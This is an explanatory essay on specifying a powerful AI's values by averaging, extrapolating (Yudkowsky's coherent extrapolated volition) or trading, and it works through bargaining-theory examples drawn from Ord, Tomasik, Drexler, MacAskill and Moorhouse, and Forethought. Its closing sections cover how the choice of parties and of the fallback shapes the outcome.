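# Gains from trade across differing values as a basis for aligning powerful AI

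## Three ways to combine conflicting values: averaging, extrapolating and trading

Value specification is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, that involves deciding and stating what a system should aim at and which limits it should respect. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) state the underlying question as "what is good, and good for whom?" Much alignment research avoids that question by building systems that do whatever their operator tells them. Klingefjord and colleagues think this falls short because some operators mean harm and because an obedient system can also do harm as a by-product. For example, a model that helps one side win an election may, under competition from rival models, become so persuasive that it damages public debate.

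The difficulty grows with the power of the system and the number of people it affects. An AI system that influences how fast an economy grows, or how a whole society treats its animals, follows one policy for everyone, even though people disagree about what that policy should be. They can't each choose a different policy, the way readers who dislike one newspaper can buy another.

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an alignment target, and training a model on the target. They define an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a numerical score that training increases. Conflicts between values are handled in the reconciling step, and there are three broad ways to do this. Averaging combines preferences on each question into one middle or most popular answer. Extrapolation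 means predicting what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and acting on the prediction. Trading lets each party (a person or group whose values count in the specification) get what it wants on the questions it cares about most, in return for giving way on others. No one has yet specified the values of a powerful AI by trading, so the evidence about trading comes from bargaining theory, experiments with negotiators and voters, and analyses of proposed designs.

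### Two groups and four questions

Suppose two groups, A and B, want opposite things on four questions that one AI's policy must settle: how to treat animals, how much privacy to protect, how far to accommodate religious observance, and how fast to let the economy grow. Each group divides 100 points among the questions according to intensity, meaning how much it cares about each question compared with the others.

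| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of animals | 60 | 10 |
| Privacy | 20 | 30 |
| Religious observance | 15 | 20 |
| Speed of growth | 5 | 40 |

A group that gets its way entirely on a question scores all the points it placed on it. If the AI follows a policy halfway between the two positions, each group scores half its points on that question, and each group's scores on separate questions are added together. Real disagreements rarely fit this scoring rule. For instance, a halfway policy on religious observance may be worth much less than half the points to a believer.

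The table also doesn't show which group cares more overall, because each group has 100 points however strongly it feels. A's 60 points on animals mean that animals matter to A three times as much as privacy does, but not that A would suffer more from losing on animals than B would from losing on growth.

### Averaging

The simplest average splits every question down the middle, which gives each group 50 points. A majority vote on each question is another form of averaging, but it picks the most popular answer instead of the middle one. If A has 51 percent of the people and they vote together, A wins all four questions and scores 100 while B scores nothing. A wins even on growth, to which it gave only 5 points and B gave 40.

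In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock complained that a referendum on a single issue gives a man who passionately opposes a measure the same weight as a man who faintly likes it. Both could end up better off, by their own standards, if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange for his vote.

Some methods that developers already use to shape language models resemble averaging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score even when the workers disagree. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public submit statements about how a model should behave and vote on one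 another's, and the statements with the broadest support become its written principles. Klingefjord and colleagues found the results vague. The statements that won support included that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice.

They also object to averaging itself. They argue that values fit particular contexts, so blending what a single person in a city has learned with what a parent in a small town has learned may help neither of them. People also revise their values as they learn what matters to them, and an average gives no extra weight to those who have learned the most. Unlike Buchanan and Tullock's complaint, this one concerns what people would come to value, so it leads towards extrapolation.

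### Extrapolating

The best-known proposal for extrapolation is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

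On harder matters, predicting Fred's volition requires correcting his factual mistakes, imagining that he had more time to think, and allowing for the kind of person he wishes to be. If Fred means to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified at himself, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same procedure to all of humankind. The AI predicts what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", including how they would influence one another, and acts on the wishes that then agree. Yudkowsky names several things that should make the AI less confident. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to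 explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self.

CEV does not require unanimous agreement. Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, rises as more people share a wish and as they hold it more strongly, and falls as others oppose it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent. The proposal also leans towards caution, since the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into one specific future.

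Where the predicted wishes diverge, the AI does not choose between them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on a later version of the proposal, gives the example of pizza toppings. The AI leaves these alone because people would still disagree about them, but it stops a runaway machine from making people into paperclips because nearly everyone would, on reflection, want it stopped. In the 2004 paper, the AI keeps options open where humanity's course is not yet predictable and waits for people to decide. If the predictions are too chaotic overall, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

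Much of the appeal of CEV is that people can accept a method before they know its results. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would think a figure in between was wrong. But they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. People may differ in their values as well as their beliefs, however, and Arbital acknowledges that their extrapolated volitions probably won't all coincide.

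Leaving disputed matters alone works for pizza, since everyone can order separately, but it works less well for A and B. If the two groups still disagree about growth after learning and reflection, an AI that takes no side still lets the economy grow at some speed, which will suit one group better than the other. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20 percent another, the 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He declines to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the starting design, because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. At most, he allows a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the whole thing off.

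CEV remains a proposal, and Arbital considers it far too hard for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. Klingefjord and colleagues tried something similar in spirit but much smaller. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what they would attend to in answering three divisive prompts, one of them about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context, and the researchers combined the judgments into a "moral graph" that places the values judged wiser at the top. Some 89 percent of participants thought the graph fair, even if it did not rank their own value wisest. The researchers left training a model for later work, so participants were assessing the procedure without having seen what an AI would do with the graph.

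### Trading

Trading leaves the disagreement in place and relies on the parties caring about different parts of it. Each party gives way on questions it cares less about and gets its way on those it cares more about, a practice usually called logrolling. The word seems to come from the American frontier, where settlers could not move heavy logs alone, so they helped their neighbours and expected help in return (Miller 1999, *Logrolling*). By 1809 commentators were applying the term to political deals, mostly to condemn them. Arthur Bentley defended the practice in 1908 as the ordinary way in which legislators adjust their interests to one another, and half a century later Buchanan and Tullock likened it to trade in a market.

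Scholars of labour relations developed a similar idea. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), by Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, distinguished distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss (in MIT Sloan's summary), from integrative bargaining, which looks for agreements better for all sides. According to Sebenius's *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) was the first overall synthesis of what became negotiation analysis. David Lax and Sebenius then systematised the approach in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986).

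In an extract from their later book *3-D Negotiation* (2006), Lax and Sebenius advise negotiators, who commonly look for common ground, to list their differences too, because differences are a source of joint gain. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, their positions on where to draw the boundary were incompatible. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, and they settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag. Differences in expectations can also produce joint gain. An owner who believes in her company and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a fixed price now and a further payment if the company does well. The owner expects the further payment to be valuable, while the buyer expects it to cost little.

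In *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, a task force of the American Political Science Association (2013) calls a negotiation "fully integrative" only when someone finds a new approach that gives both sides what they actually want. It calls a negotiation partially integrative when the parties trade across issues they rank differently. The case of A and B is partially integrative, since nobody has found an animal policy that both groups like.

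The simplest trade between them gives A the decision on animals and B the decision on growth, and splits the rest as before. A scores 60 on animals, 10 on privacy and 7.5 on religious observance, for a total of 77.5. B scores 40 on growth, 15 on privacy and 10 on religious observance, for a total of 65. Both do better than the 50 they got from an even split. A gains 30 points on animals and loses 2.5 on growth, while B gains 20 on growth and loses 5 on animals. Miller points out that such a bargain doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Each side only has to know which of the two issues it cares about more.

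In bargaining theory, a package is a proposed settlement of several questions at once. Moving from the even split to the trade is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each judging by its own values. The frontier is the set of packages where any change that helps one party hurts another.

The simple trade is slightly inside the frontier. If A gets all of religious observance instead of half, and its share of privacy falls from a half to an eighth in return, A still scores 77.5 and B rises from 65 to 66.25. Another package on the frontier gives A both animals and religious observance and gives B both privacy and growth, for scores of 75 and 70. B prefers this package and A prefers the previous one, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Choosing between them requires a bargaining solution, which is a rule for picking one package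 from the frontier.

So far, we have assumed that without a deal the AI would split each question evenly. That even split is the fallback, meaning what happens if the parties do not agree (also called the disagreement point, negotiation baseline or BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The gains from trade can disappear under a different fallback. If the fallback is majority rule and A has the majority, A already expects 100 and has no reason to accept 77.5. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers groups racing to control the first AI with general, human-like ability, where the fallback is a winner-take-all contest.

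Logrolling, or vote trading, deserves some of its bad reputation in politics. Buchanan and Tullock describe a township of 100 farmers in which four or five depend on each local road. If the farmers voted on one road at a time, they would repair none, because nearly everyone would be paying for a road they don't use. When they trade votes, they repair the roads more than is worthwhile. A repair needs only 51 votes but all 100 farmers pay for it, so those who strike a bargain can ignore what it costs the other 49. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, review the research and find that vote trading is typically inefficient, with more encouraging results where voters can allocate their votes across decisions. The farmers overspend because their deals bind people who took no part in them. A package for an AI's values could avoid this problem if it had to leave every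 affected party no worse off than the fallback. This test is much stricter than a majority vote and becomes harder to pass as the number of parties grows.

Klingefjord and colleagues dismiss bargaining because participants would have to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept. They argue that this limits how many people can take part, whereas powerful AI calls for broad coordination. The objection is fair when people negotiate directly, but weaker when they state their priorities once and software searches for packages. That procedure would still need to learn everyone's points reliably, and the example of A and B assumes those points are already known.

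### Protecting animals without controlling everything

Yudkowsky also uses animals to argue that the strength of people's preferences should count. As Arbital presents the argument, vegans need not take control of a CEV procedure to ensure it protects animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. They could do so under a version of CEV modelled on a parliament, in which each participant has limited influence and may use much of it on one decision.

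In the four-question example, even a small group can gain a lot by trading. Suppose A is now a tenth of the population and B is the rest, and the fallback policy goes nine-tenths B's way on every question. A scores 10 and B scores 90. A then offers to give up its tenth of the decisions on privacy, religious observance and growth in return for the whole decision on animals. If B accepts, it loses 9 points on animals and gains 9 on the other questions, so it stays at 90, while A rises from 10 to 60. If A were slightly more than a tenth of the population, B would gain too.

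This works only because A has some influence on the other questions to give away and B cares little about animals. Under majority rule, A would have nothing to offer a bloc that votes together. If B had put 40 points on animals, A could have offered it at most 6 points in return for a loss of 36, far too little for B to give up the whole decision. Arbital describes a grimmer case, in which 90 percent of people would, even on reflection, want the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them, so strongly that a parliamentary model could not stop them.

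Some animal advocates will feel that they should not have to give up anything to get what justice requires. Arbital replies that other people don't see it as justice, and that programmers who are trying to be fair have no particular reason to listen to one side over the other. The scheme extrapolates only living humans, so animals have no influence in it and get as much protection as some humans are willing to trade for. Anyone who thinks that animals have claims of their own will find that too little.

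Trading and extrapolation can be combined, as in the parliamentary version. An AI could first extrapolate each party's values and then look for trades over the remaining disagreements. In the example with two equal groups, suppose B learns more about what animals feel and comes to share A's view of them, while nothing else changes. Both groups then score their full points on animals, 60 for A and 10 for B. Splitting the other three questions evenly brings the totals to 80 for A and 55 for B. If B instead decides on growth and A on religious observance, with privacy still split, the totals are 85 and 65.

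In a late addition to the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that his rules for weighing the balance of agreement might not belong in the AI's starting design. He reasoned that compromise is itself a rule about making rules, and that people who must compromise over every change must also compromise over whether to stop compromising. He preferred to let a strong enough agreement rewrite the starting design. But a member of the 20 percent in his example has reason to want a bargain that a later majority cannot undo.

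## Estimating how much there is to gain from trade

Before looking for a package, it helps to know whether the parties' values allow one that benefits both. In the four-question example, groups A and B want opposite things on every question, so they can both gain only because they divide their points differently. A rough way to measure the possible gain is to give each question to whichever group put more points on it. A then decides on animals and B on everything else, for scores of 60 and 90. These add up to 150, compared with 100 for an even split. If both groups had divided their points identically, their scores would add up to 100 under every package, so any gain for A would be an equal loss for B.

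The total of 150 shows only how far the two sets of priorities differ. It doesn't measure welfare, and A might not choose the package that produces it, because A gains 10 points over the even split while B gains 40.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for a change they consider much more important.

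Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that this differs from ordinary trade in one respect. A person who likes blueberries is lucky to meet someone who prefers raspberries, but for Victoria, trading with Paul is only second best to having him agree with her about animals.

People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two donations together as much as $500 for their own cause, and should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a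 dollar to their own campaign.

To check whether there is room for a trade, Ord plots each option by how good it is on each party's view. He then marks the fallback, or "default", and looks for options that both parties prefer to it. Sometimes there are none. Suppose two people can either work alone, which is worth 10 to each, or work together on one person's project, which is worth 18 to that person and 8 to the other. Either joint project would leave one of them worse off than working alone, but a coin toss between the two projects is worth 13 to each on average. They could also pick one project and compensate the person who gave way, for instance by redirecting some donations. An AI's policy will raise the same problem wherever a question has no halfway answer, and concessions on other questions can then serve as compensation.

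Ord doubts that moral trade could ever match the gains from ordinary trade. He also sees no clear way to add up the gains from moral trade, because one moral view might judge the world 10 percent better after a trade and another 2 percent better, with no neutral way to weigh the two figures. One possible measure is the extra resources each party would have needed to do as well without trading. For Victoria, this is what it would cost to prevent the same amount of animal suffering by other means. This puts the gains in a common unit, but a rich party's gains will look large simply because rich parties can buy more.

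A further difficulty is what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria gains nothing from the deal if Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. Any estimate of the gains therefore depends on a guess about what people would have done without the trade.

In practice, people have made few such trades outside politics. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any matches, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Pelc tested people's willingness to trade in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, more so for party politics than for abortion. But people with stronger views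 were less willing, and they were no more willing when the other person was more committed, although stopping a more committed opponent should be worth more to them. The most common practical worry was that the other side would not keep its word. Survey answers may also overstate what people would do with their own money.

Pelc argues that political polarisation reduces the scope for trade, because people's beliefs on separate issues line up with their party loyalty. But two sides that disagree about every issue can still trade if each concedes issues it cares less about, so polarisation removes the gains only if it also makes both sides care most about the same issues.

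### Compromise instead of a contest

If Ord's traders don't reach a deal, they can return to what they were doing before. In the AI race that Tomasik describes, deep ecologists and animal welfarists who don't reach a deal fight for complete control. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this eliminates most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, the fight is worth 50 to each on average.

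Suppose instead that they agree to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some members of every species and make up for some of the losses with robot animals and simulations that leave out the suffering. If the ecologists consider this about 60 percent as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Tomasik chose these figures for illustration. Some ecologists would reject robot animals outright.

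On a graph with one side's score on each axis, the parties' expected scores from a contest lie on the straight line between the two complete victories, at a point that depends on their chances of winning. Along that line, one side loses a point for every point the other gains. If the frontier of possible compromises bulges outward from the line, some compromises are better for both sides than the contest. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists score 100 − *u*²/100 when the welfarists score *u*. The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists go from 0 to 10, because the welfarists can begin with the animals that the ecologists will hardly miss. They lose 19 when the welfarists go from 90 to 100. If the two sides stop where their scores are equal, each gets about 62.

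The frontier for A and B bulges outward for the same reason. If B initially decides everything, letting A decide about animals raises A's score by 60 and lowers B's by 10. Letting A decide about growth would raise A's score by 5 and lower B's by 40. A sensible bargain therefore transfers issues like animals, where A gains much more than B loses, and leaves issues like growth to B.

These gains depend on the parties roughly agreeing about who would win. On Tomasik's curve, no compromise gives both sides more than about 62. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of victory, each expects 70 from the contest, so no compromise will satisfy both. Tomasik suggests that this kind of disagreement is one reason animals fight more often than the model predicts, and that overconfidence is one reason opposed charities don't cancel out their spending.

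A frontier may bulge because the parties want different resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs iron-rich planets to make paperclips and another that needs stars to power simulations of flourishing minds. They can trade planets for stars. A frontier may also bulge because one party's wants are limited. Someone who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself can get it from a tiny part of the universe, so she would much rather accept a compromise that guarantees her that part than take a small chance of getting everything.

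If neither of these features is present, there is no gain. If one faction wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and both need the same metal, a guaranteed two-thirds of the metal is worth no more to the paperclip faction than a two-thirds chance of all of it. A party can even prefer fighting to a compromise. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while a coin toss for all of it would give half the maximum on average. He thinks such agents are rare.

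### Dividing a much larger total

Powerful AI could greatly increase the resources available to everyone. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argues that this prospect would make people less inclined to fight over their shares. He calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if it leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off.

His argument relies on diminishing returns, which he models with logarithmic utility. Under this assumption, doubling a small fortune is worth as much as doubling a large one. Suppose two sides start with half a unit of resources each, and a tenfold increase counts as a gain of 1 (a logarithm to base 10). If the total grows to 1,000 units and a side takes half, it has 500 units, a thousand times what it started with, for a gain of 3.00. If it takes 90 percent, it has 900 units, for a gain of 3.26. The additional 400 units increase the gain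 by less than a tenth.

The table compares this case with cases of no growth and 50 percent growth. The last two columns give the chance of success above which trying to seize 90 percent beats accepting half, if a failed attempt destroys the growth and leaves each side with its original half unit. These columns follow from Drexler's set-up but aren't his. A party with linear values gains equally from every additional unit.

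| Total to divide | Gain from half | Gain from 90 percent | Chance needed, logarithmic values | Chance needed, linear values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0 | 0.26 | any | any |
| 1.5 units | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41 percent | 29 percent |
| 1,000 units | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92 percent | 56 percent |

A party with logarithmic values would need to be almost sure of winning before it gambled on a thousandfold increase. A party with linear values gets 900 units instead of 500, and still has reason to fight if its chances are somewhat better than even.

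The result for logarithmic values depends on how much a party loses if its attempt fails. Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.26 to the gain whether or not the total has grown, so growth discourages greed in this model only if conflict might destroy the growth. If the loser instead kept a tenth of the larger total, a party with logarithmic values would need a 73 percent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, with or without the thousandfold increase. Drexler stresses the risk of destruction, but a faction that expects to gain control of a decisive AI may think it can win without destroying much.

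Drexler also thinks that the logarithmic model makes people look greedier than they are. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about getting $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. This supports his argument only if people foresee the whole expansion and make one decision about it. He accepts that a series of small decisions would be different, because people who have got used to each stage of growth may fight over the next one just as they do now.

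Some wants don't fade with abundance. Drexler notes that people who care about their rank can't all move up, although great wealth softens the problem because everyone can live well while some remain far richer. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem. That desire is related to security, because a side may fear what a richer rival could do to it. Drexler believes that unequal parties could still defend themselves, but he leaves the argument for this to further work.

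Growth also does less to resolve disputes that aren't about resources. If A and B disagree about whether an AI may read private messages, a larger economy doesn't let both have the rule they want, though it may give one group something to offer the other in return for accepting the rule it prefers.

### Satiable and linear values

The table shows that the gains from trade depend heavily on whether a party's values are linear or satiable, where satiable values are those that limited resources can nearly fulfil. *Convergence and Compromise* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) gives an example of trade working well when only one side has linear values. Most people in the example hold common-sense views and would be happy with a flourishing society spread across the Milky Way, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If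 the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly the best future they can imagine.

Such deals require the parties to differ in some way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trades based on differing expectations may become rarer, because people with superintelligent advisers might seldom disagree about the future. Other differences should last. One group may want habitable planets and another beautiful regions of space. Some people will want resources soon and close to home, while others won't mind waiting or going further away. Some will accept more risk than others, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect advanced AI to make deals easier to find and enforce.

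Parties who want the same resources can still gain from trade if their views are what MacAskill and Moorhouse call resource-compatible, meaning that some use of the resources would almost fully satisfy both. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. A society of blissful fools would be nearly worthless to the second group, but both groups might be pleased with a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good.

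They doubt that hybrid goods will help much when both views are linear. Suppose two parties with linear views have equal resources. Each can get half of its maximum by spending its own share on its favourite use. A hybrid therefore helps both only if each considers it more than half as good as that favourite, and even a perfect hybrid at most doubles what each gets. If each view's best use of matter is very specific, such as one particular kind of experience, a design that serves both views may be less than half as good as the favourite on each.

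People with similar views can have less to gain from trading with each other than people with dissimilar views. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Neither Annie nor Bob believes that anyone can worship both gods at once, so either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, even though they seem to have more in common with each other. They are like two people in the four-question example who put their points on the same question.

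Most people today have fairly modest wants, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this could change as people grow richer. They model a person's utility as *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is spending with diminishing returns, such as on food and comfort, and *y* is spending with constant returns. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 20 times the square root of *x*. Another unit of *x* is then worth more than a unit of *y* until *x* reaches 100. A person with 80 units to spend puts them all into *x* and appears satiable. With 10,000 units, the same person puts 100 into *x* and 9,900 into *y*, and bargains like someone with linear values.

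So the timing of a deal matters. While people are still fairly poor, a bargain could satisfy most of what they want with few resources. Once they are very rich, each may want as much of the universe as possible. People who bargain early also don't know what they would want after long reflection, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this might make them more willing to accept a shared procedure for finding out.

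MacAskill and Moorhouse find only weak support for the hope, held by some, that the very rich will spend their surplus on helping others, which might bring their linear values into agreement. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Giving is a much higher share of what they spend, perhaps 20 to 50 percent, because they reinvest most of their income. But linear values need not be generous, since someone might want ever more copies of themselves or want to collect galaxies.

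### Goods that everyone values a little

A million parties with linear values could have a great deal to trade, even if two of them would have little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues this using goods that many people want for moral reasons, even if they don't benefit personally, such as poverty relief or an end to factory farming. The economist Milton Friedman described the pattern in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he would benefit equally from its relief whoever paid for it, so he might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

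Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which no one else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, everyone chooses simulations. But if they all agree to produce the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, which is worth a thousand times as much to them.

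The gain generally equals the number of people divided by how many times more they value their private good than the shared one. Two parties therefore benefit only if each values the shared good more than half as much as its own. Rebecca and Christopher could accept a much lower value for Oxfam because their donations would otherwise have cancelled out. A hundredfold gain from hybrid goods would require a single design that is nearly ideal on a hundred different views. A shared good, by contrast, only has to be worth something to everyone, and the deal improves as more people join.

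Forethought works through a larger case in which 10 billion people have $100 trillion to spend on basic goods, private projects and a shared good. Basic goods have diminishing returns, while the other two have linear returns. An extra dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to the person who spends it, and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth five trillionths to each person.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
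|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar that a person gives to the shared good means 10 billion dollars given in total. That person values this total at 0.05, twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so private projects get nothing. With fewer than 5 billion people, the shared good would get nothing. Forethought concludes that spreading power widely is better, as long as people can coordinate.

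The conclusion depends heavily on what people value. Forethought expects linear values to matter in a rich future because wealthy people will soon satisfy their other wants. But people today often seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and they rarely give a much larger share after learning that charities achieve more per dollar than they thought. If that habit persists, making the shared good effectively cheaper won't increase spending on it. Spreading power can also reduce spending on the shared good. If everyone insists on one unit for themselves before contributing anything, a million people hold back a million units, while a dictator would hold back one.

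People must also share some value, and it may not be admirable. Forethought mentions a coalition that agrees on excessive punishment for wrongdoers. People may also prefer a smaller coalition. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone, and so does ten times better by joining with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people.

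The most serious difficulty is that each person would like to free-ride and let everyone else pay for the shared good. One remedy is an assurance contract, in which people pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal ruins the contract if everyone must sign, but if only 90 percent must sign, each person can hope that the others will be enough. Forethought modelled such a contract for 100 million people. It nearly always succeeded when people valued the shared good at 0.1 percent of their private good. At 0.001 percent, it succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would have paid $1 for a benefit worth $900. People with advanced technology might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that no one would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax.

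A specification for a powerful AI would resemble a tax more than an assurance contract, since one policy would commit everyone's resources at once. The parties would then be tempted to free-ride earlier, when they say what they care about. A party that pretended not to value the shared good could demand more of its private good in exchange for agreeing, and still enjoy whatever shared good the others provided.

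## Choosing the parties and what happens if they do not agree

The trades between A and B assume that there are two parties, that they count equally, and that the AI splits every question evenly if they fail to agree. Neither group negotiated these assumptions, and changing any of them changes which packages both groups will accept. Whoever sets the terms of a bargain may therefore influence the result more than the negotiators do.

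### Who counts as a party

Suppose the designers add a third party that speaks for animals and puts all 100 of its points on their treatment. Each party now has a third of the influence over every question, and the new party splits its influence evenly between the two sides on questions it has no stake in. Without a deal, the policy on animals goes two-thirds A's way, which raises A's fallback score from 50 to 60 and lowers B's to about 48.

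CEV has no such party, since it extrapolates only living humans and weights them equally. Arbital defends this mainly as a simple boundary that people can accept without a fight. Animals and the dead can't withdraw their support if the project leaves them out. If living people would decide on reflection to give them a say, the AI can do so later, but including them from the start may make a mistake permanent. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes can't withdraw support either, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the resulting future and because ignoring powerless people seems worse when they are alive.

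A reader commenting on the Arbital page doubts that this boundary is so obvious. A rich person might propose weights based on present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want weight for future generations. The reader also argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break away. Equal weights don't do this, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project.

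### Four possible fallbacks

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out that the fallback not only rules out some packages but also lets a party with little to gain from agreement hold out for better terms. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treat the theories as bargainers. Since theories don't really negotiate, nothing would happen if they failed to agree, so the philosopher has to choose a fallback. The designers of an AI also have some freedom to choose one, but real groups can walk away from a project if its fallback is worse for them than staying out.

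The table applies four fallbacks to A and B, which are again equal in size. It assumes that today's policies follow B on animals and growth and are halfway between the two groups on the other two questions. It also assumes that B has 80 percent of the power to shape AI. The best deal for one group is the package that leaves the other exactly as well off as it would be without a deal.

| Fallback | Without a deal | Best deal for A | Best deal for B |
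|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | A 17.5, B 75 | A 71, B 75 | A 17.5, B 97 |
| Equal shares | A 50, B 50 | A 88, B 50 | A 50, B 92 |
| Present power | A 20, B 80 | A 67.5, B 80 | A 20, B 97 |
| Lottery | A 50, B 50 on average | A 88, B 50 | A 50, B 92 |

Starting from the status quo reassures people who are afraid of losing what they have, but it also preserves any existing injustice. The comment on Arbital describes someone who becomes dictator of the world overnight and wants to be fair. People would have good grounds to object whether the dictator redistributed everything equally or left everything alone. If one group's talks fail, the status quo may not continue, because another group may build a powerful AI anyway.

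Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, favour a version of equal shares for a person torn between moral theories. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. An imagined representative of each theory spends its share or uses it to trade with the others. If one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, they can agree to buy bed nets against malaria instead, much as Rebecca and Christopher could agree on Oxfam.

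Splitting works for money, but Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that some choices can't be split. A person who could stop a runaway trolley by pushing someone in front of it must either push or not. Whether an AI may read private messages is a similar choice, since giving each group half the world's computers doesn't settle which rule the AI should follow.

The current distribution of power is the most realistic fallback if the parties would otherwise compete to build the first powerful AI, as in the race Tomasik describes. Strong parties have little reason to abandon a bargain that starts from the power they already have. But weak parties are then doubly disadvantaged, because they start with less and have less to offer.

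In a lottery, which bargaining theorists call the random dictator, one randomly chosen party decides everything, and each party's chance of being chosen is proportional to its size. The lottery and equal shares give A and B the same scores because neither group can do worse than lose all four questions and score zero. The lottery becomes dangerous when the winner would do something far worse to the others.

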